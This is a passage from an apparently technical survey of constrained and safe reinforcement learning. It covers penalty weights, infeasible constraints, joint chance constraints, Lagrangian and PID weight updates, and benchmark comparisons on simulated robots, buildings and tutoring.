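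If the designer adds up redundant constraints, the same danger counts twice and the policy becomes overcautious. Conflicting constraints can trap the policy near its starting point, because each pushes it back when it moves in the other's direction. Yao and colleagues point out that averaging the constraints' gradients should in principle still lead to the optimal policy, but it is difficult to learn by trial and error.

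At each update, their method goes through the constraints in random order and drops any that is redundant or conflicts with one it has already kept. It then picks one of the remaining constraints at random to use, and takes a smaller step if it has dropped many. They tested it on a car that earns reward for driving in a circle while staying within a boundary, a maximum speed and a minimum speed. The table averages results from four learning algorithms, each with weights that adjusted during training. A worst cost above 1 means the car broke at least one limit on average.

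| Treatment of the three constraints | Reward | Worst cost relative to its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Add all three | 22 | 2.94 |
| Use the most violated | 5 | 2.73 |
| Use one at random | 213 | 1.44 |
| Gradient shaping | 197 | 0.72 |

Adding the constraints together was the least safe way to handle them and also earned little reward, so the problem was a failure to learn rather than a trade of safety for reward. Gradient shaping didn't completely solve it, as one of the four algorithms still had a worst cost of 1.18. With only the boundary and maximum-speed constraints, the average was 1.11. The method's convergence bound also includes a term that grows with the number of constraints left out, so training may settle near a good policy without reaching it.

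Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach a target without hitting obstacles or collapsing. They searched for penalty weights that reduced collisions without losing too much task reward, and found none. Recovery RL did better by handing control to a second policy near danger, but that policy still had to balance the two risks. It ignored collisions when the weight on collapsing was high, and tended to collapse in front of obstacles when the weight was low.

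Objective suppression reduces the influence of the task reward as the predicted risk rises and gives more weight to whichever risk is more likely. The parameter κ sets how quickly the task reward's influence falls.

| Method | Task reward | Collisions | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalties | 1,134 | 69.7 | 0.39 |
| Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.5 | 0.42 |
| With objective suppression, κ = 3 | 1,215 | 4.4 | 0.43 |
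| With objective suppression, κ = 1 | 1,176 | 2.9 | 0.54 |

The setting with the fewest collisions had the most collapses, which suggests that a reduction in one risk still offset an increase in the other, although results varied by about as much across the five training runs. In a driving simulator, objective suppression cut collisions to about a third of Recovery RL's level and lane departures to 39 percent of it. Task reward fell by a third, from 125 to 83, though Zhou and colleagues call the loss small.

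### When the constraints cannot all be met

Suppose a robot may not go faster than 1 metre per second near people, but its deadline requires at least 3. No speed x satisfies both. Leaving out the task cost, separate hinge penalties give

minimise w₁·max(x − 1, 0) + w₂·max(3 − x, 0)

If w₁ is larger, the answer is x = 1, and the robot misses its deadline. If w₂ is larger, the answer is x = 3, and the robot goes at three times its speed limit. With squared penalties and equal weights, the answer is x = 2, which breaks both requirements. Multiplying both weights by a thousand doesn't change any of these results.

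A solver for the constrained version of this simple problem would report that no solution exists. The penalised problem has a minimum, so its solver reports success and returns a compromise. That can be useful, as it was for the heating controllers. But unless the designer checks each violation separately, they can't tell from the result that the requirements contradict each other, or which one the robot fails to meet.

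A designer who finds a violation can't immediately tell what caused it. The weight may be too low, or the penalty may be quadratic. *Penalty methods to compute stationary solutions in constrained optimization problems* (2022) notes that a quadratic penalty can leave some violation at every weight. Raising the weight helps to distinguish these cases from constraints that contradict each other. If the constraints are compatible and the problem is well behaved, the violation shrinks towards zero as the weight rises. In the speed example, where the constraints contradict each other, both violations stay at 1.

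A solver can also get stuck at what *An Inexact First-order Method for Constrained Nonlinear Optimization* (2018) calls an *infeasible stationary point*, where some constraint is still broken but the solver can't reduce the violation any further with local steps. This doesn't prove that the constraints are incompatible, because a feasible solution may exist elsewhere. According to *Optimization with Least Constraint Violation* (2020), detecting infeasibility in nonconvex problems involves many of the difficulties of finding a global optimum. Training a neural network policy is a nonconvex problem, so a failed search over penalty weights can't show that the requirements were impossible to meet together.

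One explicit alternative is to find the solutions with the least violation and then choose the one with the lowest task cost. *The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization* (2021) points out that this gives the same answer as the ordinary constrained problem whenever the constraints are compatible. The fallback rule in the building study by Chen and colleagues followed the same order. The designer still has to decide how to measure the combined violation. In the speed example, the sum of the two violations is 2 at every speed from 1 to 3 metres per second, so the choice among those speeds would depend on task cost. The sum of their squares is lowest at 2 metres per second.

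Girgis and colleagues warn that if one constraint is infeasible, progress on the others could stop completely. In their method, the weights on the task and all the constraints sum to one. A constraint that the system can never meet keeps gaining weight, which leaves less and less for the task and the other constraints.

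## What changes when safety must hold at every step?

Two policies with the same average number of unsafe steps can have very different chances of a breach. Suppose each delivery takes 100 steps. Under policy A, the warehouse robot is too close to people for all 100 steps in 1 percent of deliveries, and never too close in the rest. Under policy B, it is too close for one step, at a random moment, in every delivery. Both average one unsafe step per delivery, so a penalty of w per unsafe step adds w to each policy's expected total. Raising w increases both totals equally, so the optimiser still picks whichever policy does the task better.

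| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe steps per delivery | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that a given step is unsafe | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of any unsafe step in a delivery | 1% | 100% |

A constraint that must hold at every step rules out both policies. A joint constraint with a limit of 1 percent allows A and rules out B. Many controllers use a weaker constraint than either, which limits the chance of a violation at each step separately. That limit treats A and B alike, as the middle row shows. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, argue that a guarantee for the whole run is generally more meaningful when the task has a fixed length. They note that if a system runs indefinitely, its chance of never leaving the safe area is zero under mild assumptions, which is why separate limits are popular for such systems.

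Policy A is safer than B only for some kinds of harm. If harm grows with time spent in danger, as with exposure to heat, one bad delivery under A does as much damage as a hundred under B, and the sum is the right measure. If a single breach does all the harm, as with a collision, B is a hundred times worse.

### How small risks add up

Suppose the robot has 10 constraints, and at each of 100 steps it breaks each one with probability 0.001, independently of everything else. The chance of at least one violation is

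1 − 0.999^(10 × 100) ≈ 0.63

A designer who checked the steps one at a time would find the robot about 99 percent safe on each, yet it would break a constraint in nearly two out of three deliveries. Reducing the risk for the whole delivery to 1 percent requires each of the thousand individual risks to be about 0.00001. If deliveries then become ten times as long, the risk per delivery rises to 9.5 percent.

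The chance of a breach depends heavily on whether the violations are independent. It would be 0.1 percent if all thousand violations always happened in the same deliveries, and 100 percent if no delivery ever contained more than one. So the individual risks don't determine the joint risk, and a designer who doesn't know how violations are correlated needs a bound that covers every case.

### Dividing a risk budget

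That bound is Boole's inequality:

P(at least one violation) ≤ sum of the probabilities of the individual violations

The union bound holds whether or not the violations are independent. A run with three violations counts three times in the sum of the per-step violation probabilities but only once in the probability of at least one violation, so the sum can't be smaller. The sum is also the average number of violations per run, so a tight enough constraint on that average implies a joint constraint.

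The designer can use the inequality to divide a risk budget δ among the constraints at every step. If each constraint stays within its allowance at each step, and the allowances add up to at most δ, the joint constraint holds. With δ = 0.01 and a thousand step-and-constraint pairs, an equal division gives each pair 0.00001.

Mestres and colleagues turn this into a cost for reinforcement learning. With one constraint, 100 steps and δ = 0.01, an unsafe step has a cost of 0.9999 and a safe step has a cost of −0.0001. If the total cost averages zero or less across runs, the chance of any unsafe step is at most 1 percent. Discounting weakens this guarantee because later unsafe steps count for less. By their formula, a discount factor of 0.99 raises the bound from 1 percent to 1.7 percent over 100 steps, and to 30 percent over 500, unless the designer tightens the limit.

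An equal division is simple but wasteful. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) point out that it gives a vehicle the same risk allowance whether an obstacle is far away or very close. When position errors follow a normal distribution, the allowance determines the safety margin. If their standard deviation is 10 centimetres, dividing a total risk of 1 percent equally over 100 steps requires a margin of 37 centimetres at each step. If only ten steps pass near a shelf, the robot can divide almost all of that risk among those ten, which reduces their margin to 31 centimetres.

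Their controller chooses how to divide the risk among the steps while it plans. It caps the total risk at 0.15 over ten predicted steps and penalizes any risk it uses below that cap. When they raised the penalty tenfold, the simulated vehicle took a longer route that stayed further from an obstacle. A badly chosen penalty can make the vehicle take too much or too little risk within the cap, but it can't make the planned risk exceed the cap.

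### When the bound is too cautious

In their review of optimisation under probabilistic constraints, *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, Geng and Xie (2019) report that most people divide the budget equally among the constraints, which can be quite conservative when there are many. They add that the bound can also be too conservative when violations are correlated, and to some extent even when violations are independent and the budget is divided optimally.

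If violations at different steps are independent and the risk budget is small, adding up the per-step risks overstates the joint risk by a negligible amount. For example, a thousand steps that each have a violation risk of 0.00001 have a joint risk of 0.995 percent, while the sum gives a bound of 1 percent.

Correlation is the bigger problem, because a system that is unsafe at one step is often still unsafe at the next. Under policy A, the true risk is 1 percent and Boole's bound is 100 percent. A designer relying on the bound would reject A even if only half of all deliveries had to be safe. For policy B, whose violations never coincide, the bound is exact.

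The bound can also rank policies wrongly. Schmid and colleagues give an example of two policies with the same task cost. One fails with probability 0.1 at the start and is then unsafe for three steps. The other fails with probability 0.2, only at the last step, so it is unsafe for one step. With a penalty of λ per unsafe step, the expected penalties are 0.3λ and 0.2λ. The optimiser therefore selects the policy that fails twice as often, however large λ is.

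### A controller that records whether it has failed

Applying the penalty once per run instead of at every unsafe step would fix this, but it makes the optimisation harder. The standard method, *dynamic programming*, works backwards from the last step, finding the best action in each state from the costs still to come. It needs a cost that depends only on the current state and action, but a once-per-run penalty also depends on whether an earlier step was unsafe.

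Schmid and colleagues solve this by adding one binary variable, b, to the state. It starts at 1 and becomes 0 for the rest of the run if the system leaves the safe area. The controller receives a reward of λ at the end if b is still 1. In effect, a failed run lowers the total reward by λ once, however long the failure lasts. For a given λ, dynamic programming finds the best policy.

The algorithm can find λ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains the right value, because raising λ never makes the optimal policy less safe. It ends with two policies, one slightly too risky and one slightly safer than required. At the start of each run, the controller picks one of them at random. If one policy is safe in 85 percent of runs and the other in 95 percent, picking each half the time gives exactly 90 percent. This random choice can meet the requirement even with the ties described earlier,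 where no value of λ singles out the right policy.

The need for memory is general. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives each of several safety costs its own budget and its own allowed probability of exceeding it, and the policy has to depend on information about the run so far as well as on the current state. (Separate probabilities are still not a joint constraint. Ten limits of 1 percent each allow a joint risk of up to 10 percent.)

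Schmid and colleagues used a simulated vehicle and a model of a fishery to compare their method with an earlier one that penalizes every unsafe step. The vehicle has to stay near a central point, and the fish stock has to stay large enough to recover.

| Task | Required safety | Penalty per unsafe step | Penalty once per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, first layout (cost) | 90% | 7,580 | 7,260 |
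| Vehicle, cheapest area unsafe (cost) | 60% | 5,822 | 4,122 |
| Vehicle, cheapest area unsafe (cost) | 10% | 4,113 | 1,522 |
| Fishery (catch, higher is better) | 75% | 121.69 | 130.13 |

In the second layout, the earlier method is too cautious partly because it estimates safety with Boole's inequality, which makes its policies look less safe than they are. At a required safety of 10 percent, calculating the safety exactly lowers the cost from 4,113 to 3,330, and applying the penalty once per run lowers it to 1,522. In the fishery, the inequality would have ruled out every policy, so the comparison uses the exact safety for both methods.

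Few designers would accept a vehicle that is safe 10 percent of the time, and the advantage is much smaller at 90 percent. Schmid and colleagues note that the bound's excess caution disappears as the probability of staying safe approaches one, but how close it has to get depends on the length of the run. Policy A is 99 percent safe, yet over 100 steps the bound still overstates its risk a hundredfold.

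### After the first failure

Once b is 0, the run has already failed and further violations don't count, so the optimal policy minimises task cost alone. In the first layout, a vehicle that strays into the forbidden area leaves as fast as it can under the per-step penalty, but under this policy it carries on through. A warehouse robot with this policy would have no reason to avoid other people once it had come too close to one.

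In the fishery, a per-step penalty causes a different form of the same problem. With one penalty per run, the policy catches whatever remains when the stock is already close to collapse. With a penalty per step, an early collapse incurs many penalties but a late one incurs few, so the policy protects the fish until near the end and then wipes them out.

Schmid and colleagues call such policies "controversial" for many applications. They consider the joint constraint suitable if the system starts afresh after each run, the designer repeats the task very many times, and a constraint no longer matters once the system has broken it. A collision with a person does not meet the last condition, because a second collision is as bad as the first. A designer could also limit the average number of unsafe steps, which would favor policies that return to safety after a violation.

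### Failing on purpose

A policy may even fail deliberately from the start. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-step example in which doing nothing costs 0 and counts as a failure, while trying costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required safety is 25 percent, the policy with the lowest average cost tries in only half of the runs. Trying every time would double the safety to 50 percent without raising the cost of a successful run. The standard policy doesn't do this because runs that fail at zero cost lower its average.

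The same exchange rule applies here, but only to the risk that the constraint allows. This can be reasonable for room temperatures, as in the building study, but it makes no sense for aircraft crashes, where the fuel left unburned would count as a saving.

One remedy minimises the cost of safe runs only. If failed runs were ignored with no other change, a controller could lower its cost by turning a high-cost safe run into a failure. The remedy therefore also lets the controller leave out high-cost safe runs, provided the runs it counts are enough to meet the safety requirement. If several policies tie, a further step picks the safest.

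This was tested on a simulated robot that had to get past obstacles and reach a target within 15 steps, with a probability of 60 percent. The cost was the robot's total speed.

| Obstacle layout | Failed runs, standard | Failed runs, new | Safe runs, standard | Safe runs, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 6.85 | 16.38 | 16.23 |
| Simple with a slit | 0.68 | 6.75 | 16.23 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 6.83 | 13.30 | 12.63 |
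| Balls | 0.73 | 4.10 | 9.21 | 7.04 |

The standard policy's failed runs have almost no cost because most of them barely leave the starting point. Under the new objective, the robot fails only while attempting something risky, such as passing through the slit, and its successful runs have a cost between 1 and 24 percent lower. The probability of failure is about the same under both, but the robot now uses the permitted risk to do the task better instead of to avoid doing it.

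### Learning from one result per run

These results come from dynamic programming on a grid of states, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Reinforcement learning can handle larger problems, but a joint constraint gives it only one pass-or-fail result per run to learn from. Schmid and colleagues had to train in three stages, starting with a very high reward for safety and lowering it at the end. Training took 91 to 132 minutes, and the result was worse than dynamic programming in three of the four layouts. Mestres and colleagues found that the pass-or-fail form tended to stall learning on their robots, so they trained with a smoothed version of the sum from Boole's inequality. The cautious bound remains attractive partly because it gives the learner a signal at every step.

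A middle course is to apply the hinge to each run's total safety cost. Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared this with an ordinary limit on average cost, using CarGoal1, the level below the previous section's CarGoal2 task. The risk-neutral agents had to keep their average cost per run below 25, the benchmark's limit. The risk-sensitive agents had to keep their average *excess* over 25 close to zero, so a low-cost run couldn't offset a high-cost one. The table covers five training runs with 1,000 test runs each.

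| Limit on | Trained for | Return | Average cost | Runs over 25 | Average cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | A range of budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Average excess | A range of budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Average cost | A budget of 25 only | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Average excess | A budget of 25 only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

The agent in the first row meets the benchmark's limit, yet more than a third of its runs go over 25, and some go over 50. Limiting the excess instead cut the share of runs over budget by about three quarters and lowered the return by only 2 percent. For agents trained for a single budget, the improvement was larger, but the return fell by 18 percent.

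All four agents could see how much cost they had already accumulated (a later section covers methods that track the remaining budget), but that information wasn't enough by itself to keep an agent within budget. Another agent, which had a limit on its average cost but couldn't see its running total, went over budget in 29.2 percent of runs. That was slightly less often than the two agents that had the same kind of limit and could see their totals.

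An average excess of zero would mean that no run went over budget. The agents' target was a small tolerance above zero, partly because requiring exactly zero may leave no margin. The average excess is about 7.6 in the first row and 0.6 in the second, so at most 2.4 percent of the runs in the second row can have cost 50 or more. A run within budget can still contain unsafe steps, because the budget applies to the run's total cost.

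A theorem that guarantees safety "with high probability" may also bound only an average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm selects during learning keeps its *expected* cost within the limit. The probability refers to the randomness of learning, and the paper states that single runs may exceed the limit. A policy that exceeded the limit in a third of its runs, like the one in the first row, could satisfy the theorem.

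## Does adjusting the weights during training solve the problem?

Several of the experiments described so far changed the weights during training instead of fixing them in advance. In this approach, called the *Lagrangian method*, the designer sets a limit for each constraint and the algorithm searches for the weight. It raises the weight while the policy breaks the constraint and lowers it while the policy is within the limit.

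### The update, step by step

With task cost F, safety costs Cᵢ and limits dᵢ, each round of training has three steps:

1. Improve the policy at the current weights by reducing F + Σ λᵢ(Cᵢ − dᵢ).
2. Run the policy and measure each safety cost Cᵢ.
3. Update each weight: λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η(Cᵢ − dᵢ)).

The first step is the same weighted sum as before, in which the limit doesn't affect the choice of policy. The limit matters now because it also appears in the third step. The step size η determines how strongly the weights respond. With η = 0, the weights never change and the method is an ordinary fixed penalty.

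Take the robot with a speed limit of 1 metre per second and the curved task cost (10 − x)²/18, for which the shadow price is 1. At weight λ, the best speed is 10 − 9λ, or zero if that is negative. Starting from a weight of zero, the first six rounds go as follows for two step sizes:

| Round | Weight, η = 0.05 | Speed (m/s) | Weight, η = 0.15 | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
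| 2 | 0.45 | 5.95 | 1.35 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 3.72 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 2.50 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 1.01 | 0.94 |

Both runs approach the right weight and the right speed without the designer needing to know the shadow price. With the smaller step size, the robot breaks the limit in every round, but by less each time. With the larger one, it stands still for two rounds and then swings above and below the limit. If η is above 2/9, the swings grow instead of shrinking.

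### Setting a limit instead of a weight

The main benefit of adjusting the penalty weight during training is that the designer no longer has to search for it. In the sparsity example from Ramirez and colleagues, a neural network could keep at most half of its parameters. They started with one penalty weight that was too low and one that was too high, then narrowed the interval by bisection. The next five training runs left 68.1, 54.2, 39.0, 46.9 and 50.5 percent of the parameters. They stopped at 50.5 percent, slightly over the limit, because they had decided to accept anything within one percentage point of the target.

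According to Ramirez and colleagues, a constrained method can solve the same problem in a single run. Adjusting the weight made each run only 1.6 percent longer (8.30 minutes instead of 8.17), so one run with adjustment takes about a seventh as long as the whole search. The example provides little evidence about accuracy, because all seven networks classified at least 99.96 percent of the training data correctly.

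In the classifier experiment described earlier, none of 20 fixed weights came close to the target of 70 percent. Ramirez and colleagues also tried the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the Lagrangian method, and 15 of them reached the target. With the five smallest, including zero, the weight didn't grow enough before training ended.

In the successful runs, the weight settled at about 1.83, between 1 and 2.15, the two fixed weights whose results were closest to the target. The classifier was 84 percent accurate, compared with 74 percent at a fixed weight of 2.15, which overshot the target. A step size is easier to choose than a fixed weight because it mainly affects how quickly the algorithm reaches the solution, whereas a fixed weight determines what the solution is.

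The weight is also a useful diagnostic. Ramirez and colleagues note that a weight that never stops growing often means that no solution can meet the constraint. (It can have other causes, as the building study below shows.)

### Overshoot and oscillation

The method responds to a violation only after it has happened. If the weights start at zero, the first policies are trained with no penalty for unsafe behavior. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that proofs of convergence have relied on the weights changing more slowly than the policy. The policy may therefore break a constraint for many rounds before the penalty takes full effect.

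Oscillation has a related cause. Ignoring the floor at zero, the weight is its starting value plus η times the sum of all past differences between the cost and its limit. Control engineers call this kind of accumulation *integral control*. The weight is at its highest when the cost falls back to the limit, so it keeps pushing the cost down, below the limit.

The speed problem with the straight-line task cost −x shows the effect clearly. Suppose the algorithm changes the speed and the weight together in very small steps, with the weight changing at the rate α(x − 1). The speed then changes at the rate 1 − λ, and combining the two gives

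x″ = −α(x − 1)

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction, so the speed swings around the limit and never settles. Stooke and colleagues add a term to the weight's rate of change that is proportional to how fast the cost is changing, βx′. The equation becomes

x″ + βx′ + α(x − 1) = 0

The new term acts like friction, so the swings die out. The full method, called PID control, sets the weight from the current excess over the limit, the accumulated excess and the latest rise in the cost. In one simulated robot task with a cost limit of 200, the ordinary method oscillated throughout training, while the PID version damped the swings and had far fewer violations. However, PID control gives the designer more settings to tune.

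Damping can also solve the earlier cosine example, where no fixed weight gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues found that the ordinary update fails there too, because it either oscillates or gets stuck at one end of the interval. With strong enough damping, the update reached the constrained solution at every limit they tested.

Damped updates can reach the constrained solution because they are equivalent to the *augmented Lagrangian method*, which adds a squared penalty to the weighted total. For a limit of 0.5, the constrained solution is π/6. At the right weight, the total has a maximum there, with a second derivative of −1.155. A penalty of (c/2)(sin x − 0.5)² adds 0.75c to the second derivative. If c is above about 1.54, the second derivative becomes positive, so the maximum becomes a local minimum and small downhill steps can settle there.

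### When only the average is safe

The weights can converge without producing a good final policy. Suppose the algorithm fully optimises the speed in every round of the straight-line speed problem. The robot travels at 10 metres per second when the weight is below 1 and stands still when it is above 1. A round at top speed raises the weight by 9η and a round at rest lowers it by η, so the weight stays near 1 and the robot travels at top speed in about one round in ten.

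The average speed over the rounds is then 1 metre per second, which is the limit, and the average task cost equals that of the constrained solution. But the robot moves at ten times the limit in some rounds and doesn't move in the others. When training stops, the designer gets one of these two policies.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that the same thing happens in the monitoring problem, where an agent must divide its time between a base and two regions. The designer can't stop the updates at some round and assume the current policy is close to optimal. Saving every policy from training and choosing among them at random would give the right averages, but storing them all is impractical for neural networks.

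Their solution is to keep updating the weights after training. In the training phase, the algorithm draws random combinations of states and weights and trains a single policy that takes both as input. The policy thereby learns the best behaviour for every set of weights. After deployment, the agent starts with all weights at zero and repeats two steps:

1. Act for a fixed number of steps, using the behaviour that is best at the current weights.
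2. Raise the weight of each requirement that fell short over those steps, and lower the others, but never below zero.

In the monitoring problem, a region's weight tracks how far the agent has fallen short of the time it must spend there. When the shortfall is large enough, the agent moves to the region and stays until it has made up enough of the time. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran this for 1,000 blocks of ten steps. No single block had the right division of time, but averaged over all the blocks, the agent spent exactly the required third of its time in the region.

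A theorem about such runs assumes that some policy meets every requirement with room to spare, that rewards are bounded, and that each block's average is an unbiased estimate of the current behaviour's long-run average. Under these assumptions, a run's long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1. The expected average task reward is at most ηB²/2 below the best possible, where B is the largest amount by which a single step can differ from its target. A smaller η tightens this bound but makes the weights respond more slowly.

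An ordinary Lagrangian method could also keep training after deployment, with a similar guarantee on averages, but it would have to relearn its behaviour whenever the weights changed. In the monitoring problem, the policy switched behaviour about 8,000 blocks after the weight had changed enough to require it.

In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. The test had no separate task reward, so it doesn't show how much the method lowers task performance.

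This guarantee applies to each run, so it is stronger than a constraint on the average across runs. But it still allows careful periods to make up for dangerous ones. That is fine for dividing time between regions, but it would be a poor rule for keeping a robot away from people. The floor at zero limits how much careful behavior can offset later violations, but the agent can still break the limit first and compensate afterward.

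A newer method, from *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026), includes the accumulated violation in the state. The penalty on further violations grows with that total up to a fixed maximum, so the reward function doesn't have to change while the agent learns. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that with high probability the total violation and the total loss in reward after T steps both grow no faster than about √T. A hundred times as many steps therefore allows ten times the total violation, or a tenth as much per step. Safe steps can also offset unsafe ones in the violation total.

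### Fixed and adjusted weights on eight tasks

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed comparison of fixed and adjusted weights in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They used eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium. In four, a simulated robot has to navigate or interact with objects while avoiding hazards. In the other four, a walking or running robot has to move forward as fast as possible within a speed limit. For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds for each weight. They scaled the training signals so that reward and safety had equal influence on each update at a weight of 1.

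As the weight rose, both return and cost fell, apart from small stretches in two tasks where the return rose slightly. The shape of the trade-off varied a great deal:

- In the Circle task, lowering the allowed cost below about 20 sacrificed a lot of return, while raising it above 20 gained little.
- In the Button task, each extra unit of allowed cost brought roughly the same gain.
- For the hopping robot, return rose steeply up to a cost of about 25, slowly between 25 and 300, and steeply again after that.

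The right weight therefore depends on both the task and the limit. It is also hard to find, because results at the same weight differed widely between seeds.

Spoor and colleagues then set two cost limits for each task and compared a fixed weight chosen for each limit based on the sweep, the ordinary Lagrangian update and a PID update. The table gives average return, with average cost in brackets, for five of the sixteen settings.

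| Task and cost limit | Fixed weight | Ordinary update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) |
| Circle, 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
| Walker, 25 | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8) |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089 (284) | 2,940 (315) | 3,366 (387) |

No method was best in every setting. Among the methods whose average cost was within the limit, the ordinary update had the highest return in seven settings, the PID update in six and the fixed weight in two. In the remaining setting, all three exceeded the limit. The ordinary update exceeded the limit in four settings, by at most 11 percent. The other two methods each exceeded it in seven, and the PID update's average cost in the Goal task was nearly three times the limit.

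The comparison is somewhat unfair to both the fixed weights and the PID update. Spoor and colleagues chose the fixed weights from smoothed curves, and some of these weights clearly missed the cost target. On Circle, for example, the trained agent used less than a fifth of the allowed cost. They tested the PID update with only one combination of settings, which left out the term that responds to the latest rise in cost.

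The average cost can also be within the limit when some results exceed it. With the fixed weight, HalfCheetah's average cost was 284, below the limit of 400, but its standard deviation was 428, so some results must have been well above the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

### Learned controllers for buildings

The building study by Chen and colleagues tested fixed and adjusted weights in a setting where they already had an estimate of the shadow price. Alongside the predictive controllers described earlier, they trained neural network policies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, in three ways:

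- a fixed penalty, using the competition's own comfort weight
- a Lagrangian method that started from the same weight and raised it while comfort loss exceeded a target
- projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one that a model of the building predicts to be safe (a method for a later section)

They tested the policies on four combinations of building and climate left out of training. The table gives the total loss per step in thousandths (lower is better), with the part due to comfort in brackets.

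| Training steps | Runs per method | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 150,000 | 3 | 68.8 (11.3) | 67.1 (8.7) | 54.0 (0.12) |
| 400,000 | 3 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1,200,000 | 2 | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3,000,000 | 2 | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

Training with the fixed penalty never produced a policy that protected comfort, even though the penalty's weight was about four times the estimated shadow price. A policy that truly minimised the same objective would have met the comfort requirement, so the exchange rule doesn't explain the failure. Chen and colleagues suspect that the learning signal was too weak, because all the rooms in a building share one reward and a violation in one room hardly changes it.

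The Lagrangian method did much better, but it didn't work as the theory describes. Its weight never settled. It rose from 1 to between 19 and 30 after 400,000 steps, and reached 61 and 50 in the two longest runs. Comfort loss in training fell below the target of 0.3 only in rounds where the simulated building was almost empty. On the held-out buildings, it ended at about five times the target. Chen and colleagues didn't test a fixed penalty with a larger weight, such as 30, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from adjusting the weight and how much from making it larger.

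Projection protected comfort from the start, but its energy use and emissions worsened after about 1.3 million steps, and Chen and colleagues couldn't identify why. The rankings are uncertain because each method had only two or three runs. At 400,000 steps, the three methods' total losses overlapped, and only their comfort losses differed clearly.

On the competition's hidden buildings, the fixed penalty scored 0.0585, projection 0.0499 and the Lagrangian method 0.0354. All three are about three to five times worse than the hard-constrained predictive controller's 0.0119.

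### A tutoring simulation

Olukola and Rahimi also report an advantage over a fixed penalty in *MC-CPO* (2026), though it is harder to interpret. They trained a simulated tutor that earns reward when students are engaged, with limits on three costs: too little progress, too little intellectual challenge, and engagement without learning. With 15 concepts to teach, the fixed penalty gave exactly the same results as no penalty. Their method, which adjusts its weights by the Lagrangian update, cut the cost for too little challenge from 19.0 to 9.7 and the cost for engagement without learning from 27.1 to 23.1. Engagement fell by about 6 percent.

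The method also prevents the tutor from teaching a concept before the student has mastered its prerequisites, so the adjusted weights may not be the only reason for its better results. The comparison with a fixed penalty was also weak. With 25 concepts, Olukola and Rahimi tried five penalty sizes from 0.05 to 5 and got identical results. They explain that the penalty term was close to zero because students learned so little at each step. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the method would do against a fixed penalty large enough to affect training.

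The adjusted weights also did not reliably enforce the limits. With 25 concepts, 8 of 10 training runs met all three limits, within a tolerance of 10 percent. Simulations based on data from two real tutoring platforms used stricter limits, and only 2 of 10 runs succeeded on one platform and none on the other.

### Simple and elaborate algorithms

Researchers have developed more elaborate algorithms to avoid the Lagrangian method's violations during training. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), for example, recalculates the penalty coefficient from scratch at every update and aims to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. But in OpenAI's early benchmark *Safety Gym* (2019), the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium, Ray and colleagues found that CPO performed poorly next to simple Lagrangian methods. The team, which included Joshua Achiam, one of CPO's developers, called the result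 surprising.

Later benchmarks don't repeat that ranking. *SB-TRPO* (2025) tests algorithms on Safety Gymnasium tasks and also measures how often a run is completely safe. In its tests, the Lagrangian version of PPO often collapsed to poor reward, poor safety or both. CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, were safer on some of the harder tasks, but often with negative rewards. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of industrial planning problems, found CPO and the Lagrangian version of TRPO among the three most stable algorithms. Lagrangian methods that learn from stored past experience were less consistent. The same way of adjusting the weights can therefore do well or badly depending on the learning algorithm it is used with.

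## How does the trade-off appear in language model training?

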